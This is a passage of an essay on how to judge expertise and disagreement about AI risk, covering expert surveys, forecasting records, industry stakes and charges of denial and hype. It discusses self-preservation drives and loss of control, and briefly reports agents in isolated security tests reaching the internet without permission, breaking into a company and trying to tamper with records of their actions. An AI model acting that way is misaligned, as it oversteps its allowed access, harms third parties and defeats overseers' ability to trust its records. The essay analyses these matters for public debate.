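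Estimating AI risk can require expertise outside machine learning. Suppose a machine-learning researcher thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that by 2040 somebody will build an AI system able to run a national power grid. He guesses that there is then a 50 per cent chance of a government handing the grid over to it, and after that a 20 per cent chance of the system causing a disaster before anyone can stop it. Multiplied together, these give a risk of 8 per cent. An engineer who has spent her career on the grid accepts his first figure, but puts the second at 10 per cent and the third at 2 per cent. Her answer is 0.16 per cent, fifty times lower than his, although they agree about the machine learning.

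The researcher has contributory expertise only on the first figure, and any Nobel Prize he has is for work relevant to that figure alone. On the other two he is using referred expertise, applying experience from one field to questions in others. His view on those is still useful, because he may have seen systems fail in ways the engineer would never think of, and she may be too confident in her colleagues.

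McQuillan treats Hinton's earlier promotion of AI as a substitute for radiologists and his later warnings as two examples of the same hype. The radiology example also illustrates the limits of referred expertise. Hinton's knowledge of neural networks helps him judge whether one can read a scan, but whether a hospital can do without radiologists depends on what else they do, which radiologists know more about than he does.

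The same reasoning applies to eminent people who are not worried. LeCun's near-zero estimate also depends on what companies, armies and governments will do, and he is no more an expert on that because of his work on neural networks than Hinton is.

### What machine-learning researchers have read

Researchers in a smaller area, usually called AI safety, study how advanced systems might go wrong. Field surveyed AI experts to find out how much the wider AI field knew about AI safety ideas. He sent the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Of the respondents, about two-thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Only about 9 per cent were safety researchers, and most of those had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

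One of the terms he asked about was *instrumental convergence*. This is the idea that AI systems with quite different goals would tend to adopt the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because a system that has been switched off can't achieve anything. In all, 63 per cent of respondents had either never heard of the term or had heard of it and knew nothing more. Another 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of it, which doesn't match the paper's own figures.)

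Field compares the situation with computer security, quoting the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's remark that a software developer isn't necessarily a cybersecurity expert. Collins and Evans would agree. But not knowing a term is weak evidence of not knowing the idea. In the same survey, 43 per cent had little or no familiarity with "empirical risk minimisation", the textbook name for choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training examples, although many of them must do this in their work. Similarly, 51 per cent agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AI, so a fair number of people had reached the conclusion without knowing the technical term.

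The groups differed sharply in their opinions. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
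| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Across the whole sample, 77 per cent agreed with the last statement, and 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. At least a fifth of the respondents must therefore have agreed with both, so there is less consensus than the 77 per cent alone would suggest. The two views are compatible, since a person can think that a risk deserves attention and that the newspapers exaggerate it.

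Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting it. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field ran one test of his explanation, randomly assigning respondents one of four short readings, three of them warnings about advanced technology and the fourth an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. People can't learn much from a reading of under five minutes, but the result doesn't support his explanation.

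The 10 per cent response rate makes all the percentages uncertain, because people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. If so, the true share of machine-learning researchers who know the safety literature is even lower.

People can know a literature thoroughly and still be wrong, as astrologers are. Instrumental convergence passes Collins and Evans's test of continuity with existing science, because researchers can look for self-preserving behaviour in systems they have trained. Another of Field's terms, "coherent extrapolated volition", is harder to classify. This is the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if we were wiser and better informed. It is mostly a claim about values, on which safety researchers have no more authority than anyone else.

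### The admission rule for 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent attempt to survey AI-risk specialists as a group, which also required deciding who counted as one. It was a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds from September to November 2025. Of the 272 participants, who came from 37 countries, 214 finished every round.

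To join, a person needed either at least two years in a relevant role or at least three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. Relevant roles included jobs at AI research laboratories, safety organisations, government AI agencies and policy think tanks, and university posts with a focus on AI governance or risk. Research contributions could include policy documents and widely circulated drafts. The organisers invited people from a database and through referrals, and also let people nominate themselves.

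The study divided AI risk into 24 kinds, from discrimination to weapons. Participants answered an overall question about their main concerns, but otherwise rated only the kinds on which they considered themselves expert, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. This follows the third wave in treating nobody as an expert on the whole subject. However, although the organisers checked who could enter the study, they let participants judge their own expertise on each kind of risk.

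Participants estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy or privacy. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing one if companies and governments carried on as before. AI systems with dangerous capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5 per cent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21 per cent. If companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions, only five risks stayed above 10 per cent, but all 24 stayed above 5 per cent.

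These figures look high compared with the LEAP panel's forecasts. The panel's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25 per cent chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together these imply a chance of roughly 15 per cent by 2031. The Delphi participants gave a single category of risk a higher probability over a slightly shorter period, even though their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high.

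Part of the gap arises because the Delphi study also counted harms to institutions and reported averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reported medians. Who took part probably matters too. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that participants may have been especially worried about their own subjects. They describe their results as consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which means that 2 per cent and 20 per cent would count as consistent.

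Choosing experts by their experience can affect the answer as much as choosing them by their stake in the issue. People usually take jobs at AI safety organisations because they already think AI is dangerous. The fitter in the permit dispute had no such reason for servicing filters, so her experience is better evidence that she is likely to be right than a safety researcher's is. On AI risk, the membership objection is strongest here, and it applies to the third wave as well as to post-normal science.

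Experts in the Delphi study also answered a question that Collins and Evans would have given to citizens. They rated how responsible various groups were for dealing with each risk, and for most risks they rated developers of general-purpose AI and governments highest. "Responsible" covered having the skills to act, causing the harm and having an obligation to act. Experts can claim some authority on the first two, but the third is a matter of values, and Saeri and colleagues say that the disagreement about responsibility was largely normative. The participants judged users and other affected people to be the most vulnerable to AI, but being one of these people did not qualify anyone for the panel. Ordinary users might have agreed with the experts about who is responsible. They might also have had opinions about how to compare a million deaths with the loss of a democracy, a comparison already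 built into the study's severity scale.

Admitting the public would not necessarily make the forecasts more alarming. In the LEAP survey, members of the public put the chance of a harmful AI event by 2050 at 35 per cent, a little over half the experts' figure.

### Could a good record replace a certificate?

If neither qualifications nor experience reliably identifies people who are right about AI, an official could look at how often they have been right before. This method strongly appeals to outsiders because checking a forecast takes much less knowledge than making one. It also doesn't require other experts to recognise the forecaster, so it could admit a farmer and exclude an astrologer.

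Researchers already select people this way. *Superforecasters* are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in a tournament to predict risks to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with events on the 38 questions that now have answers. Four of those questions concerned AI, and progress was faster than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

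| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the AI questions, the people with the best records did worse than the specialists. Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the existing trend.

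The specialists may have done better on AI partly because they were optimistic about technology in general. Predicting faster progress than the superforecasters made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about carbon capture. They expected machines to be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, while the superforecasters expected about half that. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

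Later surveys have found that specialists still underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey that LEAP ran in November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of the problems in a very hard programming test in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A note below the post points out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them. The jump was therefore smaller than it looks in percentages, but the median forecast for reaching 33 per cent was still years too late.

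McQuillan's forecasts can also now be checked. In September 2023 he said that AGI would certainly not arrive within three years, and that the language-model bubble might well burst in that time. Most specialists would probably say he was right about AGI. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert didn't expect a majority of the panel to agree that AGI existed until 2050, although the panel's definition was demanding, since it required AI to beat very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's own vote settles the question, so an official who relied on this date would be relying partly on the choice of panel members. The bubble had not burst by September 2026. Two forecasts are far too few to rank McQuillan against anyone, and most people who speak about AI risk have made even fewer that can be checked.

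The greater problem is that a good record on short-run questions doesn't show who is right about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the most and least accurate forecasters held much the same range of views on the long-run risks to humanity, and the correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero. If an official had kept only the best forecasters, the smaller panel would still have disagreed about as much.

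Choosing experts by their track records could also produce a panel made up entirely of AI systems. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, in September 2026, and others came second and fifth. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a separate contest, a team of ten professional forecasters finished very slightly ahead of a team of the ten best bots, by a margin far too small to be statistically significant. The professionals had won comfortably a year earlier.

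A regulator might reasonably use such a system to predict next year's cybercrime losses. It would be strange to rely on one to say how dangerous AI is, and it may also be less accurate on that question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that governments mostly need conditional forecasts, such as what would happen to crime *if* they cut police budgets. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Questions about long-run AI risk are almost all conditional, because so much depends on what governments and companies do next.

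### The people who build the models

Many of the people who know most about the newest AI systems work for the companies that sell them. They train the models and can test versions that nobody outside has seen. They make up a large part of the core-set on questions about what these systems do. Their salaries, and often the value of their shares, depend on the answers. But an official who barred them would be in much the same position as someone reviewing the safety of CERN's collider without any particle physicists.

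Both the stake rule and the Delphi study's admission rule let company staff in. Saeri and colleagues disclose that some participants may work for organisations with an interest in AI, and argue that anonymous answers and pooled results limit any influence from this. Anonymity protects employees who want to contradict their employers, but pooling doesn't remove a bias that many participants share. Readers also can't give company answers less weight if they can't tell which ones they are.

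It also isn't obvious in which direction to correct them. A company gains when investors think its models are powerful, but loses when a government thinks they are dangerous enough to restrict. McQuillan thinks the first motive is stronger, and regards warnings about extinction as advertising for the technology. In Field's survey, people in industry were more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, which fits the second motive better, but the difference was small and only about a sixth of his respondents worked in industry. Safety researchers were by far the most worried group, but they have a stake too, because funders would have little reason to pay for their work if the risks were trivial.

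AI company leaders, who have the largest stake, have recently been the most accurate about the speed of progress. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the next 18 months or so. He found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

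So an official who had ignored company leaders because of their stake would have been worse informed. But those leaders were forecasting their own products, with knowledge of unreleased models and some power to make the forecasts come true. Todd's comparison also covers a single period of fast progress, when anyone with a motive to predict such progress would have looked right. Most importantly, being right about how soon a model will write good software doesn't make someone right about whether society can cope with it. A chief executive who addresses that second question is using referred expertise, just as Hinton is.

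A company's actions can be better evidence than its statements. After Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model, some members of the LEAP panel took the decision as a sign that AI had reached a dangerous level of capability. That inference relies on the company's private judgement, which outsiders had limited means of checking. Still, withholding a product means giving up revenue, so the decision deserves more weight than a speech about the dangers of AI.

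The same test works for individuals, and it supports the part of McQuillan's proposal that would give technology workers the right to be heard. An engineer who saw a safety test fail can say what happened without forecasting anything. If she also owns shares in the company, there is more reason to believe her, because her report could cost her money.

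## Can anyone be called a denier of AI risk?

People who disagree about AI risk often accuse each other of bad faith, not just error. Some who warn of catastrophe call their opponents deniers, and some opponents call the warnings advertising. Either charge, if true, would give officials a reason to discount one side, including some very well-qualified people.

### The charge of denial

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, defines *AI risk denial* as dismissing or unreasonably doubting the scientific consensus on the dangers of AI, wording he adapted from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial. He argues that denial has already delayed action on the climate, and that AI may leave less time to recover. He compares the sudden arrival of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person, to a temperature rise of 100 degrees in a week.

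He calls it "pure denialism" to deny that existing AI systems pose any risk, but concedes that doubt about the risk from future superintelligent ones is better called scepticism, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. On his own terms, someone who thinks superintelligence won't kill us is not a denier. But he doesn't keep to this distinction. He introduces his list of sceptical objections by stressing the need to understand "denialists' mindset", and the list mixes technical predictions ("Superintelligence is Impossible") with priorities ("Something Else is More Important") and values ("Let the Smarter Beings Win").

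*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) extended the catalogue and sorted the objections by the type of mistaken thinking behind them. Sorting them this way assumes that every objection is mistaken. Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, had objected that doomsday scenarios need a long chain of events, any of which might fail to happen. *AI Risk Skepticism* calls this incorrect because AI already does harm and will do more as it becomes more sophisticated. That doesn't answer Shermer, since present harm doesn't show that every event in the chain will happen. A better reply, which Yampolskiy had made in 2021, is that many different chains of events could lead to disaster.

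Other writers use "denial" for doubts about how powerful AI is. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, criticises journalists who say that AI is incompetent, that it only matches patterns, or that it will have little effect on the economy. A person could reject all three claims and still think AI is safe. Mounk also concedes that the promised productivity gains have yet to appear, so his disagreement with those who expect little economic effect is only about the future. His best example is an essayist who condemned ChatGPT in the *New Yorker* and admitted that she had never used it, because refusing to look at evidence is closer to denial than misjudging it.

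In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) objects to the label altogether. She was replying partly to Louis Rosenberg, the head of an AI company, who had written that denial would leave people less prepared for the risks. She says the word lets AI's promoters dismiss their critics as frightened or ill-informed, when many critics understand the technology and are fighting its spread because it harms workers and artists. She is right that opposing a project is different from denying a fact, since a union can know exactly what a machine does and still not want it in the factory. But critics who also say that the systems don't work are making a factual claim, and they can be wrong about it.

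### The charge of hype

Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decision-making. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), he reverses the comparison with tobacco. He argues that AI companies talk about harm they might cause one day, whereas tobacco companies asked for more research into harm they were already causing. In his view, this talk makes documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small.

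Most of Kayser-Bril's evidence concerns timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models, but none of them paused. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about extinction from a letter by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and moments later praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken the Act.

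These events could fit either a deliberate strategy or executives who were worried but unwilling to stop while their rivals carried on. Kayser-Bril doesn't claim to have found a secret meeting like the one at the Plaza Hotel, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed that the message worked and repeated it. His comparison with nuclear power also weakens his case. He says the nuclear industry has always played down the danger of its reactors, which suggests frightening the public is usually bad for business.

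Company motives can't explain every warning either. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warns that humanity could lose control of AI. Of the paper's 22 authors, four list a position at OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, and most of the others work at universities or research institutes.

A sincere warning could still distract people. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes how the possibility of extinction makes every other problem look trivial. Optimistic forecasts can have the same effect, because people expect a well-behaved superintelligence to solve the remaining problems, for example by making fusion power commercially viable. This worry about priorities is reasonable even if nobody is lying. To confirm it, someone would have to show that attention to extinction takes effort away from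 present harms, for instance by finding regulators who moved staff from present harms to extinction risk.

Both accusations conflate several questions that Morris (2026) separates in *VET*. She classifies statements about AI by valence, effectiveness and trajectory (roughly, whether AI is good, how well it works and where it is going) and uses these to compare narratives of hype, doom, denial and normalcy. Bender thinks AI is harmful and oversold, while Mounk thinks it is powerful and could turn out very well or very badly, and neither says it is safe.

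### What do the experts agree on?

Under Yampolskiy's definition, someone can be a denier only if there is a scientific consensus to deny. As evidence of a consensus, he cites open letters with thousands of signatures and new industry coalitions, which he says show agreement that it is important to spend resources on making AI safe. But someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 could sincerely sign such a letter.

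*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a consensus about what to study. One of its topics is how to assess the risk of losing control of AI, which suggests that researchers do not yet agree on the answer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing to an official statement of the evidence. More than 100 independent experts helped to write it, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It treats three futures as plausible up to 2030: AI progress could slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically. It also cautions that experts differ widely on how likely a loss of control is, as Inside Privacy notes in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. A sceptic who expects progress to level off therefore holds a view that the report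 considers plausible.

It is much firmer about some present harms. It describes the use of AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images as well documented, although nobody has good figures on how common this is. Someone who said that criminals don't use AI would contradict a well-supported finding.

Chan and colleagues argue that rapid acceleration should be taken seriously. They define an intelligence explosion as AI systems doing so much of the research on their successors that years of progress take months or less. Whether this happens depends partly on *r*, the returns to research effort. Better AI adds to the research workforce, but each further advance is harder to find. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added workforce and progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out, and if it is above 1, progress keeps speeding up.

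Estimates from historical data put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else interfered, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

But researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Chan and colleagues say that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow. Nobody knows whether they do. Long training runs might also slow progress, though there is no direct evidence on how much. The paper, from which a sceptic could take most of her case, concludes that an explosion is possible, that the evidence is preliminary and mixed, and that AI has not yet reached the threshold.

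Expert opinion has also changed. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported overall scepticism about both an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. Eric Horvitz, who convened the panel as the association's president, co-wrote the 2026 paper. If disagreeing with most experts were enough to make someone a denier, anyone warning about superintelligence in 2009 might have counted as one.

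### Three claims and four criteria

Someone might deny a particular finding even without a general consensus. Sceptical claims differ in how well they meet Weinel's criteria for a genuine controversy, which are continuity with science, expertise, supporting work and an ongoing argument among specialists.

The first claim is that current systems lack some ability, such as solving extremely hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, collected 50 such problems as Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath test. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best system scored about 5 per cent when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, then solved the last problem still unsolved by AI.

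The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected errors affecting 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems. But the corrections can't explain the jump. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty, and the best system of 2025 got no credit for any of them, it would have solved only about 9 per cent of the sound ones.

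Someone who said in July 2025 that AI couldn't solve these problems was nearly right. If she added that it would take another ten years, she was badly wrong, but she wasn't denying anything, because the result that refuted her didn't exist yet. It would be denial if she saw the new result, found no fault in it and kept repeating her claim. She could still argue that a test score doesn't show that AI can do a mathematician's job. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that AI can do well on tests without making people more productive at work.

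People who repeat reassuring findings should also check the dates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, based on evidence from before December 2025. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be taking security tests in isolation, but they coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. This doesn't refute the report's finding, because the report defined loss of control as leaving nobody with a clear way to regain it. But quoting the finding after July without mentioning the incident would be misleading.

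The claim that catastrophe is improbable is different, because no test can settle it soon. Experts on both sides have relevant knowledge and argue with each other openly. The supporting work on both sides is thin, consisting mostly of models, laboratory studies and theory. This is a genuine controversy by Weinel's criteria, and he doesn't claim they can show which side is right. A person with a low estimate may be mistaken, but calling her a denier itself misrepresents the evidence.

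Weinel's criteria don't fit the claim that regulation is unnecessary, because that claim is mainly about what a society should do. Two people can accept every figure in Chan and colleagues' paper and still disagree about whether more safety is worth the risk of a slower supply of new medicines. Yampolskiy's definition blurs the distinction between accepting the facts and agreeing on policy, since he says that denial is often implicit, as when people accept the science but fail to act on it. By that definition, a minister who believed the warnings but voted against a bill because it was badly drafted could count as a denier.

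Arguments against regulation do often rest on factual claims, such as that companies already test their models thoroughly. Officials can check those separately.

### How much evidence does it take to dismiss a catastrophe?

A sceptic can be honest and still too quick to dismiss a risk. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, accused the journal *Nature* of this. Huw Price is a philosopher who used to be academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies risks to human survival. He was responding to an editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and called the warnings "fearmongering narratives". His argument goes roughly like this:

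1. The worse a possible disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it.
2. Advanced AI might cause a disaster that killed everyone.
3. So we can safely ignore that possibility only if we have very good grounds for thinking it extremely improbable.
4. The people who dismiss it have not given such grounds.

Conclusion: they should not dismiss it.

Price uses the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in every 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people still means 800 deaths on average.

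Sceptics would find it very hard to show that the risk is below that limit, because they have to allow for their own mistakes. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that the risk is one in a billion, and is 99 per cent sure that the argument is sound. If it isn't, she would put the risk at 1 in 1,000. Her overall estimate should then be about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times Price's limit, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that her argument is unsound. She would need to be about 99.99 per cent sure of her argument to get down to the limit.

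One objection is that nobody has real probabilities for an AI catastrophe. Price answers that NASA had no large trials to rely on when it launched the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. Its managers said they were aiming for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. NASA still had to decide whether to launch. The comparison is fair but limited, because the engineers who warned against the launch had designed the part that failed, and Price accepts that nobody has such direct knowledge of future AI systems.

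Another objection is that a low bar lets in any alarm that is frightening enough. Weinel imagines waking up convinced that kiwi fruit cause lung cancer. If he announced that they would wipe out humanity, Price's principle alone would seem to require an inquiry. Price replies that the expertise of whoever raises the alarm matters, and that the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny. This is a good answer to *Nature*, but it means that the principle can't work alone. Some test like Weinel's has to come first, and it should apply to alarms as well as to doubts. Unlike the kiwi fruit claim, the warnings about AI pass this test, since researchers with relevant expertise have done work on them and their colleagues are still arguing about that work.

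The conclusion also depends on what "dismiss" means. Paying a few researchers to study a risk costs very little, so a very small probability can justify it. Stopping AI development for ten years might cause deaths by delaying medical treatments. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government with the power to slow AI research could use it to help a favoured company. A risk of 1 in 100,000 might justify the research but fall far short of justifying the ban. Price's own recommendation is mild. He wants people who work on immediate risks and people who work on long-term risks to stop competing and cooperate.

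So he has a good case against anyone who wants the subject dropped, but a much weaker one against a sceptic who thinks the risk is small, supports studying it and opposes a ban. The low bar is a rule about when to act, so it can't show that her estimate is too low.

### Who pays for doubt?

Climate scientists have evidence that companies paid people to dispute their findings. Yampolskiy compares the AI industry with tobacco and oil, but his evidence is mostly that its researchers have a stake in whether AI is judged dangerous. He also reports that some senior researchers contacted the people who wrote a paper on deliberately malicious AI, because they worried it would affect funding for the field. That may have been improper pressure, but it falls far short of what the tobacco companies did.

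*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) makes the comparison with tobacco in more detail, focusing on universities. It argues that large technology companies fund academics for some of the same reasons that cigarette companies did: to look responsible, influence which questions researchers ask and find sympathetic experts. This shows how an industry could distort research. To show organised denial, someone would also have to identify a well-supported finding that the money had helped to obscure.

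AI companies and their investors also spend heavily on politics, but they don't all want the same policies, whereas the cigarette companies published their "Frank Statement" together. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

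Spending money to defeat a law is lobbying, even when the law is good. The coating company is entitled to tell the council that a lower limit on solvent would eliminate 200 jobs, and to pay for posters saying so, but not to hide a test showing that the solvent harms children. Similarly, an AI company that says a safety bill would help its foreign rivals is making a policy argument, which voters can reject. But it would be misrepresenting evidence if it told a committee that its agents had never left a test environment when its own logs showed that they had.

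Kayser-Bril describes a case that comes closer to denial. In early 2026, Meta and YouTube were in court, accused of designing addictive products, and their experts argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies. Tobacco companies used the same defence, though this case concerns social media more than the AI risks Yampolskiy had in mind. Defendants are entitled to challenge the evidence against them, so whether this was denial depends on whether their experts described the research accurately.

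An AI company may have less need to dispute published findings, because it can often decide whether any are published. Chan and colleagues note that much of the evidence about an intelligence explosion will exist only inside the companies, which use their newest systems internally first. Reporting laws either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must report. The public learned what was in the files of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson because a paralegal copied them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider placing independent auditors inside some AI companies and requiring standard reports on how much research AI systems are doing and on incidents involving them. Officials could then compare a company's public statements with its records.
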